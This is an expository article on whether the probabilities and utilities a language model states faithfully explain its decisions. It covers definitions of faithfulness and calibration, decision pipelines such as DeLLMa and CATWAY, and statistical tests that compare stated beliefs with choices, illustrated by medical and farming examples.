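# Faithfulness of stated predictions and utility scores as explanations of language-model decisions

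## What it means for stated numbers to explain a decision

A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. People consult chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, about decisions that depend on facts nobody yet knows, like whether a patient has a disease. A user can ask the model for a recommendation, and also for numbers for how likely each possibility is and how good or bad each outcome would be. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a rule that turns these numbers into a choice. The numbers therefore look like a full explanation that the user can inspect, recompute and correct.

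A language model's stated numbers may not explain its decisions. The model produces a probability the same way it produces any other text, and Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that the number may have no connection with any decision the model makes.

### A patient, two errors and a threshold

Suppose a model reads a patient's record and writes that the patient has a certain disease with probability 0.30. This number is a *stated probability*, and the unknown fact of whether the patient has the disease is the *state*. Each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how good it is: −5 for a missed case, −1 for a false alarm, and 0 for a correct decision.

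| | Patient is ill (0.30) | Patient is healthy (0.70) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Do not diagnose | 5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The expected cost of an option is its average cost, with each state weighted by its probability. Diagnosing has an expected cost of 0.70 × 1 = 0.7 and not diagnosing has an expected cost of 0.30 × 5 = 1.5, so the model should diagnose. For any probability p, the two expected costs are 1 − p and 5p, which are equal when p = 1/(1 + 5), about 0.17. Diagnosing is the better option above this *decision threshold*. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) builds test questions on the general form, in which a missed case costs r times as much as a false alarm and the threshold is 1/(r + 1). With r = 2, the threshold rises to one third, so the model should not diagnose at a probability of 0.30.

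For any number of options and states, the expected utility of option a, given the evidence x, is

$$EU(a \mid x) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid x)\, u(a, \theta)$$

where θ runs over the states, P(θ | x) is the probability of each state and u(a, θ) is the utility of choosing a when θ is the true state. The rule is to take the option with the highest total.

A single decision reveals little about the numbers behind it. Every probability from 0.17 to 1 leads to a diagnosis at these costs, so a match between the stated 0.30 and the decision is weak evidence that the 0.30 mattered. The decision also doesn't separate the model's beliefs from its values. A model that diagnoses after writing 0.10 may have used a higher probability than it wrote, or it may have treated a missed case as worse than nine false alarms. Faulty beliefs and faulty values have different remedies. As Yamin and colleagues note,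 a developer whose medical model asks too few follow-up questions needs to know whether the model is overconfident about the diagnosis or treats questions as a burden on the user.

### Faithful, accurate, calibrated, convincing

A stated number is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the decision. It is *accurate* if it is close to the real chance, here the share of patients with the same findings who have the disease. A model's numbers are *calibrated* if they match the frequencies observed across many patients, so that about 30% of the patients given 0.30 turn out to be ill. A number is *convincing*, or "plausible" in much of the literature, if readers find it persuasive together with its accompanying text. Any of these properties can hold without the other three.

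Suppose a model has learned a false association between a harmless rash and the disease. For a patient with the rash, it estimates a 0.90 probability of disease, bases its diagnosis on that estimate and reports 0.90. The reported number is faithful because it is the one the model used, even though only 5% of such patients are ill, the model's other reports of 0.90 are wrong just as often, and no doctor believes them. Yamin and colleagues have this possibility in mind when they write that a decision maker can hold miscalibrated beliefs "in good faith".

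A stated probability can be accurate by luck. Suppose a model writes 0.30 for every patient with a cough, although only a tenth of them have the disease. One of these patients happens to have findings that put the risk at exactly 30%. The model diagnoses the disease in this patient because the record mentions that an earlier doctor suspected it, and its stated reasons for the 0.30 are too muddled to persuade anyone.

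A model's stated probabilities can be calibrated without being accurate for individual cases or explaining the model's decisions. In a clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, a model that writes 0.30 for everybody is perfectly calibrated. But that number is badly wrong for a patient whose scan is nearly conclusive, and a doctor who has seen the scan will dismiss it. If the model's decisions follow the scans, the number explains none of them. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early work on training models to state probabilities, makes a similar point, that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

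Finally, a model may write 0.30 beneath a fluent paragraph about age and family history when the real risk is 0.02, its other estimates are just as inaccurate, and its decision came from a hint in the prompt. The number is convincing but neither accurate nor faithful to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, regard this combination as possibly the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation to be the model's reasoning.

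Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies several rules for testing faithfulness. Human ratings of an explanation measure how convincing it is, since people who could already tell whether it was faithful would not need it. Explanations should not be judged against correct answers either, because a wrong decision needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. Helping users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, but the highlighting would still misdescribe how the system works. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, and propose assessing whether one is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

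Some papers on uncertainty use "faithful" more narrowly. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" to mean that the confidence a model expresses matches its intrinsic confidence. Researchers commonly estimate intrinsic confidence by asking the same question many times and counting conflicting answers. If the model answered "ill" in 30 of 100 fresh runs, a stated probability of 0.30 for "ill" would be a perfect match. Leading models typically get 0.5 to 0.7 on a score of this type, where 1 is perfect, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) treats this as weak alignment. Even a perfect score would show only that two kinds of output agree, and would not show whether either influenced a decision.

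### How the numbers connect to the choice

The requirements for faithfulness depend on how the numbers and the choice are produced. The link between them is tightest when a program makes the choice instead of the model. For example, the model writes 0.30, 5 and 1, and an ordinary program computes 0.7 and 1.5 and returns "diagnose". *Logic-LM* (2023) takes this approach to logic problems. The model translates the problem into a symbolic language and a deterministic solver derives the answer, so the reasoning is faithful by construction as long as the translation is correct. DeLLMa, a pipeline described in the next section, does something similar with probabilities and utilities.

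The guarantee covers only the step from the numbers to the choice, not how the model produced the numbers. If the model's computation already favours a diagnosis, the model may write 0.30 because 0.30 clears the threshold, and the program will then act on a number chosen to justify that diagnosis. The explanation is faithful only if the program uses nothing but the stated numbers and the model derives those numbers from the evidence rather than from a conclusion it has already reached. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a design "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still needs testing, and their warning applies here.

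A model can also write the numbers and then its choice in a single text. This is a form of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. The model computes each new word from the prompt and everything it has written so far, so the 0.30 can influence the choice, but the prompt can also influence the choice directly. *CASE* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the instruction affects the answer only through that reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. Our model would fail in this way if it wrote 0.30 whether or not the prompt included a note of another doctor's suspicion, but made the diagnosis only when the note was there.

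Under this definition, the 0.30 is at best part of the explanation if the costs of 5 and 1 appear only in the user's question, because a choice that weighs those costs has drawn on the question directly. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires completeness, meaning that the reasoning must disclose every critical cause of the conclusion, along with causal relevance, causal dependence and soundness. If the model writes out all three numbers, we can test whether they explain the choice by changing the 0.30. Replacing it with 0.10 makes the expected costs 0.9 for diagnosing and 0.5 for not diagnosing, so the choice should flip. Replacing it with 0.60 should leave the choice the same. *CASE* also points out that the model computes its internal states at the written words with access to the prompt, so information could travel through those states without appearing in the words.

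Alternatively, a researcher can ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another. Yamin and colleagues do this because, in people, stating a belief can change the decision that follows. The written 0.30 then cannot have caused the decision, because the model did not see it when deciding. At most, the report and the decision can draw on the same state inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) requires a self-report to be accurate about the internal state and also *grounded*, meaning that the report would have been different if the state had been different. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, is accurate but may not be grounded, because it may only be repeating a phrase from its training. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025)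 also requires this causal link between state and report.

Numbers that a model states in a separate conversation can carry information about its choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters. Each character weighed five attributes, such as the ceiling height of a flat, by random weights that never appeared in the training data. The researchers then asked for the weights in fresh conversations. The reported weights correlated with those implied by the models' choices at 0.54 and 0.50, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the models without this training. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters outside those examples. A correlation of 0.5 still leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. Plunkett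 and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. The training may have produced both the pattern of choices and the matching self-description without either depending on the other.

### Predicting the choice and producing it

These requirements rest on two standards for a good report, and researchers disagree about which is right. Under the behavioural standard, a report is good if it predicts what the model does. This standard has a long history in economics, where the tradition of Leonard Savage treats degrees of belief as constructs that a theorist derives from an agent's choices (Keeling and Street 2024, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*). Its philosophical version is interpretationism. Smolin and Wilder quote a formulation by Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough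 by assuming that it is rational and has them.

Smolin and Wilder measure this. For each case, they give each model 16 differently worded requests, some for probabilities and some for decisions, and infer the single hidden number that best accounts for the answers. In the most capable models, one stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive power of that hidden number, which makes it a very good report by the behavioural standard. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

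Under the causal standard, the quantity a model reports must help produce its choice, not just predict it. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean a real state that helps cause behaviour, and that a single reported number is poor evidence for such a state. Models generate words partly at random, so another run might have given a different number.

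Evidence that meets the causal standard comes from interventions, experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, they took the average difference in internal activity between high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added it while the model was deciding. The model abstained less often when they added this difference and more often when they subtracted it. The confidence that models stated in a separate pass also predicted abstention, but it captured only part of the internal signal. The intervention therefore shows that the internal signal affects the decision, and it supports the stated number as an explanation only to the extent that the number reflects that signal.

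*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) falls between the two sides. It proposes four criteria for belief: accuracy, coherence (related beliefs do not contradict each other), uniformity (beliefs take the same form across subjects) and use (the belief helps determine the output). The criteria draw heavily on decision theory and the philosophy of interpreting behaviour, and Yamin and colleagues present their own formal tests of belief reports, covered in a later section, as a behavioural version of "use". But Herrmann and Levinstein apply the criteria to representations inside the model, which they propose to check by altering them. They doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a system that nobody can pay for an honest forecast.

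The two standards give different results in the patient case. Suppose the model diagnoses everyone with a fever and a raised blood count, by a fixed rule that involves no probability, and a separate process computes the stated probability from the same two findings. The number will predict the diagnoses very well, so it meets the behavioural standard, but it fails the causal one because the diagnoses would stay the same if that process broke down. Showing that what a model writes agrees with what goes on inside it is not enough to rule out such cases. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that, across five models and four datasets, written reasoning mostly engaged the same internal concepts as the model's direct answer, but the effect of removing those concepts varied substantially with the layer of the network.

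Suppose instead that an internal probability of 0.30 does move the model towards a diagnosis, but the patient's age has a much larger effect. The model's report passes a test of causal relevance because it identifies a real cause, but it fails a behavioural test because the stated probabilities barely predict the decisions across patients. It would also fail a causal standard that required completeness.

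Friedman and Duede (2026) give a further argument for the behavioural approach in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They hold that probes, small classifiers that read information off a model's internal activity, are too coarse to distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for the purpose at hand. Belief responds to evidence, but acceptance also depends on the stakes, so observing the model under different stakes can separate them. For example, if the penalty for a missed case rises from 5 to 50 and the stated probability rises from 0.30 to 0.60 on the same evidence, the stated probability was not purely an estimate of the patient's risk.

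Which standard a hospital needs depends on what it wants to do with the stated number. If it wants to forecast how the model will treat the next hundred similar patients, the number only has to predict the model's decisions well, whatever produced it. But if a doctor knows the risk is 0.10 and corrects the model's stated 0.30, expecting the decision to change, the number has to be part of what produces the decision.

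## Pipelines that compute the choice from stated predictions and utilities

In *DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a language model forecasts the unknown facts and ranks possible outcomes. An ordinary program then converts these forecasts and rankings into probabilities and utilities, and selects the option with the highest expected utility.

The user supplies a goal, a list of options and background text. In one of the two domains that Liu and colleagues tested, the user is a California farmer with ten acres who wants to know which fruit to plant. The background text is a summary of a government report on the fruit market, with current prices and yields.

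### Forecasting the unknown facts

The model begins by listing unknown factors that could affect the goal, with a few possible values for each. When the farmer is considering seven fruits, there are 16 factors: the climate, supply-chain disruptions, and the change in price and in yield for each fruit. Each factor has three values, such as "increase", "no change" and "decrease". A state assigns one value to each factor, so k factors with ℓ values each give ℓ^k states, or about 43 million in this example.

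That is too many to forecast one by one, so the model forecasts each factor separately. For every value it picks one of six phrases, which run from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program looks up a number for each phrase in a fixed dictionary, V, and rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1 for each factor:

$$\pi_i(v \mid C) = \frac{V[w_i(v)]}{\sum_{v'} V[w_i(v')]}$$

Here C is the background text and w_i(v) is the phrase that the model chose for value v of factor i.

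In an invented example, a farmer is choosing between avocados and pears, and the only unknown is whether fruit prices will be high or low. The model writes "likely" for high prices and "somewhat unlikely" for low ones. If the researchers' dictionary maps these phrases to 0.75 and 0.5, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives high prices a probability of 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. The model never wrote that number, which depends partly on the dictionary. A dictionary with 0.7 and 0.3 for the same phrases would have given 0.7.

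To get the probability of a whole state, the program multiplies the probabilities of its parts:

$$\pi(\theta \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(\theta_i \mid C)$$

Multiplying the factors' probabilities is correct only if the factors are independent, which Liu and colleagues assume for computational simplicity. The assumption is doubtful for crops, because a poor harvest tends to push prices up. Suppose the model gives a poor avocado harvest a probability of 0.5 and a rise in avocado prices a probability of 0.5. The pipeline gives the two together a probability of 0.25, but if poor harvests drive prices up, the true probability could be as high as 0.5. A user can't attribute this error to the model's forecast, because the model never stated a joint probability.

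The program then samples states from this distribution, 64 in the main experiments, and pairs each state with every option. It therefore compares all the fruits under the same conditions, so none looks better just because it was paired with more favorable weather.

### Turning rankings into utilities

The pipeline asks the model to rank outcomes rather than score them directly. It shuffles the state-option pairs, such as "avocados when prices are high", and splits them into batches of 32. The model ranks the pairs in each batch from best to worst for the user's goal. Neighbouring batches share a quarter of their pairs in the crop experiments and half in the stock-picking ones, which links the rankings.

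The program breaks each ranking into contests between two pairs. In one variant, DeLLMa-Pairs, every pair beats all those ranked below it. In the other, DeLLMa-Top1, only the victories of the top-ranked pair count. A Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for rating competitors from their wins and losses, then gives each pair i a utility U_i such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{U_i}}{e^{U_i} + e^{U_j}}$$

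The fitting procedure looks for the utilities that make the observed wins and losses as probable as possible.

Finally, the program averages the utilities of each option over the set S of sampled states and returns the option with the highest average:

$$EU(a) \approx \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\theta \in S} U(\theta, a)$$

A plain average is enough because likely states turn up more often in the sample. For the invented farmer, suppose the fit produces these utilities:

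| | High prices (0.6) | Low prices (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocados | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Pears | 6 | 5 | 5.6 |

The program recommends avocados. If p is the probability of high prices, avocados are worth 2 + 8p and pears 5 + p, so avocados are the better choice when p is above 3/7, about 0.43. A farmer who puts p at 0.5 should still plant avocados (6.0 against 5.5), but one who puts it at 0.4 should plant pears (5.4 against 5.2).

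The result is less certain than the table suggests, partly because the states are sampled at random. With 64 sampled states, the share with high prices will almost always be above 0.43. With 16, the number Liu and colleagues used in some of their experiments, the share falls below 0.43 in about 6% of runs, and the program then recommends pears even though the stated probability is still 0.6.

The second is that a ranking gives only an order, and the choice also depends on the distances. In the table, the order from best to worst is avocados at high prices, pears at high prices, pears at low prices, avocados at low prices. Utilities of 7, 6, 5 and 2 keep that order, but avocados now average 5.0 and pears 5.6, so the recommendation changes to pears. The distances come from the Bradley-Terry fit, which uses only which outcome won each comparison, not how much money separated the two. A ranking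 without contradictions has no best fit, because stretching the distances always makes the observed order more probable, so the software needs a further rule to limit them. The 10 in the table is therefore a rating relative to the other sampled outcomes, not the model's estimate of what a good avocado year is worth.

### Results on the models of 2024

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa on 120 problems about fruit and 120 about shares. The correct fruit was the one with the highest price times yield in the following year. For shares, the task was to pick the best of up to seven investments to buy on 1 December 2023 and sell on 29 December, given two years of monthly prices. The best configurations ran on GPT-4 and chose correctly in 73.3% of the fruit problems and 64.2% of the share problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was right on 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly. Random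 guessing would average about 30%.

The problems overlap heavily. Each domain uses all 120 possible sets of two or more items from seven, so every fruit problem draws on the same seven harvests and every share problem on the same month of trading. The best of the seven fruits is available in 63 of the 120 fruit problems, so a method that chose it whenever it was available and got every other problem wrong would score 52.5%.

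Liu and colleagues also checked the forecasts against what had happened to each factor. They used expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency, so 0 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.062, Gemini 1.5 0.064 and Claude 3 0.142. When the researchers replaced the true outcomes with random ones, the models averaged 0.135, 0.113 and 0.157 respectively, with standard deviations between 0.08 and 0.1. Claude 3's error was only slightly lower with the true outcomes than with random ones, and even GPT-4's was less than one standard deviation lower. I think the forecasts from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 are promising, but the evidence is thin.

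To check the utilities, the researchers measured how often the model and human annotators preferred the same outcome in a pair. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *DeLLMa*, reported that GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 70.4% of the time and that the annotators, who were the researchers themselves, agreed with each other 77.5% of the time. In the published version, which adds five outside volunteers and has 412 annotations, GPT-4 agrees with people 68.4% of the time and people agree with each other 67.0% of the time. These similar rates make GPT-4's rankings reasonable as a stand-in for human judgement on these questions, but they don't show what the rankings were based on.

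### What the final calculation guarantees

Liu and colleagues present the pipeline as "human-auditable", meaning that a user can look at the forecasts and utilities and identify why the system made its decision. This is true of the last step, which is faithful by construction, like the solver in Logic-LM, and which a user can reproduce in a spreadsheet. Auditing it takes time, since a seven-fruit problem with 64 sampled states has 448 utilities, each attached to a state with 16 factors.

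The guarantee doesn't cover the ranking. The model should judge how good avocados would be *if* prices were high, regardless of how likely high prices are. But the ranking prompt contains the full background text and repeats all the verbal likelihoods. It also includes an instruction to choose an optimal action "while accounting for uncertainty in the unknown state", although the averaging step is meant to account for that uncertainty.

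GPT-4's written explanations suggest that it did what the prompt asked. In a choice between apples and grapefruit, it ranked an apple outcome first, citing continued drought as "very likely", moderate supply disruptions as "likely" and a rise in apple prices as "somewhat likely". If these explanations reflect how it ranked the outcomes, the pipeline counts the likelihoods twice, once in the ranking and again in the sampling. In the avocado example, suppose the model multiplies each utility by the probability of its state. At p = 0.45, the correct totals are 5.6 for avocados and 5.45 for pears. Double counting changes them to 2.63 and 2.73, so the program recommends pears.

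The utilities can also include forecasts that the model never stated. Suppose the background text mentions water restrictions and the model expects them to ruin the avocado harvest, but the list of factors covers only prices. The model can then express this expectation only by ranking avocados lower. If the utility of avocados at high prices drops from 10 to 5.5, avocados average 4.1 and pears win with 5.6. An auditor would mistake the prediction about water for an odd value judgement. Correcting the price forecast wouldn't change the choice, because even at p = 0.9, avocados reach only 5.15 and pears 5.9.

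In DeLLMa's crop problems, every utility unavoidably includes some prediction. A state such as "avocado price: increase" leaves out the size of the increase, so the model has to guess it from the background text before it can compare outcomes. Since the farmer in these problems cares only about revenue, a stricter design could have the model forecast prices and yields as numbers and have code multiply them. That wouldn't work for a goal with no formula, which is where ranking outcomes is most useful.

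The prompt asks the model for a recommended state-option pair first, then the ranking, then an explanation. Because the model writes in that order, the recommendation can shape the ranking, but the explanation can't have shaped either. In one published example, which compares avocados with grapes, the model's explanation attributes an increase in yield to avocados, then correctly notes in the next sentence that the state has a decrease. The program uses only the ranking, so this contradiction couldn't affect the recommendation directly. But a user who reads the explanation as the reason for the utilities would be relying on text that the calculation doesn't use.

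### Removing the forecasts

If the stated forecasts determine the choice, then replacing them should sometimes change it. Liu and colleagues ran a version of the crop problems in which every value of a factor was equally likely, whatever the model had written. They also tried removing one factor at random and adding irrelevant ones. All versions used 16 sampled states, and the percentages are shares of correct choices:

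| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own forecasts | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Uniform forecasts | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| One factor removed | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Irrelevant factors added | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the pipeline is robust to poor forecasts with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. Without forecasts, GPT-4's correct answers fell only from 72 to 70. This robustness is useful for making decisions, but it is a problem if the forecasts are meant to explain them.

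Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for faithfulness. The forecasts may have contributed to the choice without being decisive, as in the avocado example, where changing the probability from 0.6 to 0.5 leaves avocados ahead. Or the utilities may have already included the model's forecasts, since the ranking call still had the background text. The model's expectations would then have influenced the choice in a way that the stated probabilities don't show.

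Many choices may also have changed, with the gains and losses cancelling out. Accuracy counts only right answers, so a change from right to wrong offsets a change from wrong to right, and a switch between two wrong fruits has no effect. GPT-4's scores of 72 and 70 out of 120 are consistent with anywhere from 2 to 98 changed choices. Claude 3 went from 49 correct to 39, so at least 10 of its choices changed, and all 120 could have.

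Claude 3's result is also odd because its forecasts were barely better calibrated than chance, so removing them should have reduced its performance the least, but it reduced it the most. The 120 problems involve so few independent outcomes that I wouldn't base a theory on this result.

A better test would compare the recommendations problem by problem. It would also run the original version several times, because random sampling changes some recommendations even when the forecasts stay the same. The cleanest test would keep the utilities fixed and recalculate the averages with new probabilities, which requires no further calls to the model. This would show how much the forecasts affect the final step. Any remaining influence of the model's expectations would have to come through the utilities.

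### Pipelines since 2025

Later systems differ most in who does the final calculation and where the utilities come from. Some hand the calculation back to the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DecisionFlow*, drop DeLLMa's sampled states and have a model list the attributes of each option, score them and weight them. The total for option i is

$$O(a_i) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_{ij}$$

where r_ij is the score of option i on attribute j and w_ij is the weight. The pipeline ignores attributes with low weights. On DeLLMa's fruit problems, GPT-4o chose correctly 76.7% of the time with this method and 50.8% when asked directly. With DeLLMa-Pairs it managed only 27.5%, although the same method had reached 70.0% with GPT-4, so DeLLMa's advantage did not carry over to a newer model from the same company.

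DecisionFlow's scores are easier to read than 448 utilities, but its design loses DeLLMa's guarantee. Chen and colleagues list, among other errors, a medical case in which the model correctly calculates 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 1.26 for one strategy and 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.7) = 1.17 for another, but then declares the second one optimal. A program that picked the larger number couldn't have made this mistake. *UtilityMax Prompting* (2026) gives the model a formal utility function and a diagram of how the unknowns depend on the answer, but it has the same weakness in principle because the model itself must find the answer with the highest expected utility.

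*YUKTI* (Mishra, 2026) also does the calculation in code, but it gives every uncertain number a range. The model turns a description of a situation into formulas and labels each uncertain number as given by the user, assumed by the model or taken from a benchmark. The program redraws the numbers many times and reports how often each action remains feasible and unbeaten. For the invented farmer, if the probability of high prices could be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, avocados would score higher in about 93% of draws. The farmer learns more from this than from the scores of 6.8 and 5.6 alone. But the range is also an assumption, and a model that is overconfident about a number may give it too narrow a range.

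*PlanU* (2025) points out that DeLLMa works from a single body of text and doesn't learn from what happens after a decision. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Bellman Language Models*, address tasks that recur often enough to supply this feedback, such as customer support for phone faults. Their program uses past cases to count how often each fault occurred and how many turns each check took. It then works out the best move for each situation in advance, using costs that the company sets. When a situation comes up again, the program makes that move without calling the model, which handles only what the program can't.

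In one experiment, Vatsa and Eiers had a language model estimate the probabilities in a simulated coding task where the true values were known, and a program chose the moves from those estimates. Tasks took 29.9 minutes on average, the same as when the program used the true probabilities. When language models chose the moves themselves, tasks took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes. The estimates were good enough to decide well, but the models did not make full use of them. Estimates that exactly explain the program's choices can therefore be a poor explanation of the choices a model makes on its own.

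Giving a model the program's results was less effective than having the program act on them. On 114 phone-support tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved 31 alone, 69 with the program's list of checks in its prompt, and 102 when the program carried out the moves. A coding agent fixing bugs in a software library followed only 6.5% of the program's suggestions about when to stop.

Vatsa and Eiers also prove that an error in a probability causes no loss unless it puts the estimate on the wrong side of a decision threshold. Their example is a failed software test, which may not indicate a real fault. Ignoring a real fault loses two hours, withdrawing a sound change loses one hour, and asking a person takes a quarter of an hour either way. If b is the probability of a real fault, ignoring the failure loses the least time on average when 2b < 0.25, or b < 0.125, and withdrawing the change does when 1 − b < 0.25,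 or b > 0.75. Estimating 0.3 when the truth is 0.5 doesn't change the action, but estimating 0.8 when the truth is 0.7 leads to the wrong one. An auditor with limited time should therefore check the probabilities near a threshold.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the approach to household robots that must execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The robot's operator assigns a penalty to each mistake: 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. A program then picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. If an instruction is clear with probability 0.94 and unsafe with probability 0.06, the expected penalty is 1.2 for executing it, 1.06 for asking and 3.76 for refusing, so the robot asks. The operator can change the penalties at any time without changing the probabilities, which is hard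 to do in DeLLMa because it derives the utilities from the model's rankings.

Across three small models, each tested with and without a reasoning step, CATWAY's average cost on household instructions was 0.28. The alternatives, including a prompt that gave the model the full cost table and asked for the lowest-cost action, averaged between 0.57 and 0.83. The comparison favours CATWAY somewhat, because Derner fitted it on 432 labelled instructions and it uses eleven model calls per decision, while the prompts used no labelled examples and one call. In two unfamiliar robot settings, CATWAY's cost was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons.

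CATWAY also derives its probabilities indirectly from the model's answers. The model classifies each instruction ten times and separately rates how ambiguous, infeasible and risky it is, and a regression fitted to the labelled examples converts these answers into probabilities. This conversion alone can determine the outcome. In a simpler version that used only the ten classifications, two of the six model configurations never executed a clear instruction, because the conversion assigned too much probability to danger even when all ten answers were "clear". The final probabilities and costs fully explain what the robot does, but an operator who wants to know why it keeps asking needs to look at the regression as well as the model.

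## Whether a stated probability contains what the choice was based on

In DeLLMa and CATWAY, a program makes the final choice from the written numbers. When a model chooses for itself, its choice may have little to do with the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues test this on many patients whose true condition they know. They describe a patient to a model and ask for the probability of a disease, then describe the same patient in a fresh conversation and ask for a decision.

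The *sufficiency test* checks whether the decisions contain information about who is ill that the stated probabilities lack. The *monotonicity test* checks whether the decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Neither test requires the researcher to know how the model values each outcome.

### The sufficiency test

Suppose a model states a 0.30 probability of a disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it, so the stated probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses 50 of the patients with the disease.

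| | Ill | Healthy | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 22 | 28 | 44% |
| Not diagnosed | 8 | 42 | 16% |
| All patients | 30 | 70 | 30% |

If the choices had depended only on the 0.30, the model could not have told these patients apart, and each group would have had about 15 ill patients. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 22 to 8 less than 1% of the time. The choices almost certainly used something about the patients that the reports left out.

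In general, the test requires that at any stated probability p, the model chooses each option a equally often whatever the true state θ is:

$$\Pr(a \mid p, \theta) = \Pr(a \mid p)$$

The model in the example fails because, among patients with the same stated probability (p = 0.30), it diagnoses 73% of the ill ones (22 of 30) but only 40% of the healthy ones (28 of 70).

The test doesn't need the model's utilities because of how Yamin and colleagues define a rational decision maker. Theirs works out the expected utility of each option from its belief p, then chooses with some randomness. It sets the probability λ_a of choosing each option so as to maximize

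$$\sum_a \lambda_a\, EU(a \mid p) - C(\lambda)$$

where C is a penalty that can make it spread its choices over several options. With no penalty, it always takes the best option. The patient enters this formula only through p. The utilities determine how often the decision maker diagnoses at 0.30, which could be 10% of the time or 90%, but the rate must be the same for ill and healthy patients. The argument also covers decision makers who avoid risk or give small probabilities too much weight, because those distortions act on the belief alone.

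A model can fail the test without having more information about the illness than it reported. Suppose the 50 diagnosed patients are the older ones. The model may really estimate 0.30 for everybody but treat a missed case as worse in an older patient. If older patients also happen to be ill more often, its choices will produce the table above. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that utilities depend only on the option and the true state, not on the patient. Whether age changed the model's estimate or its utilities, a doctor who sees only the 0.30 doesn't learn that age affected the decision.

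The test also misses any influence unrelated to the illness. If the model diagnosed every patient with an odd record number, it would diagnose ill and healthy patients equally often and so pass. It would also pass if it followed a note of another doctor's suspicion, provided that doctor's suspicions were no better than chance. A stated probability can therefore pass without fully explaining the choice.

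The test can also miss an unfaithful report when the stated probability is very accurate. If that probability equals the true chance of illness given everything in the record, no choice based on the record can add information about who is ill, so the model would pass even if it ignored the number when deciding.

### The monotonicity test

With a penalty of 5 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm, the advantage of diagnosing over not diagnosing is 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1, which rises linearly with p. Other penalties also give straight lines. As the stated probability rises, the share of patients that the model diagnoses must therefore either keep rising or keep falling, apart from flat stretches. No utilities can explain a model that diagnoses 20% of patients at low stated probabilities, 60% at medium ones and 30% at high ones. A share that falls throughout would pass, because the test also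 allows for a decision maker that prefers wrong diagnoses.

Yamin and colleagues give the model a third option, to defer the decision. Deferring is most sensible when the case is unclear, so its share can rise and then fall. The test handles this by giving each option a weight, d_a, which is how much better the option is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. If q_a(p) is the share of choices that go to option a at stated probability p, the average weight

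$$m(p) = \sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a$$

must never fall as p rises. The researchers don't know the weights, so a program looks for any that satisfy the condition. The model fails only if there are none.

In this invented example, the weights are 0 for "healthy", 0.5 for deferring and 1 for "ill":

| Stated probability | "Healthy" | Defer | "Ill" | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.2 |
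| Medium | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| High | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.8 |

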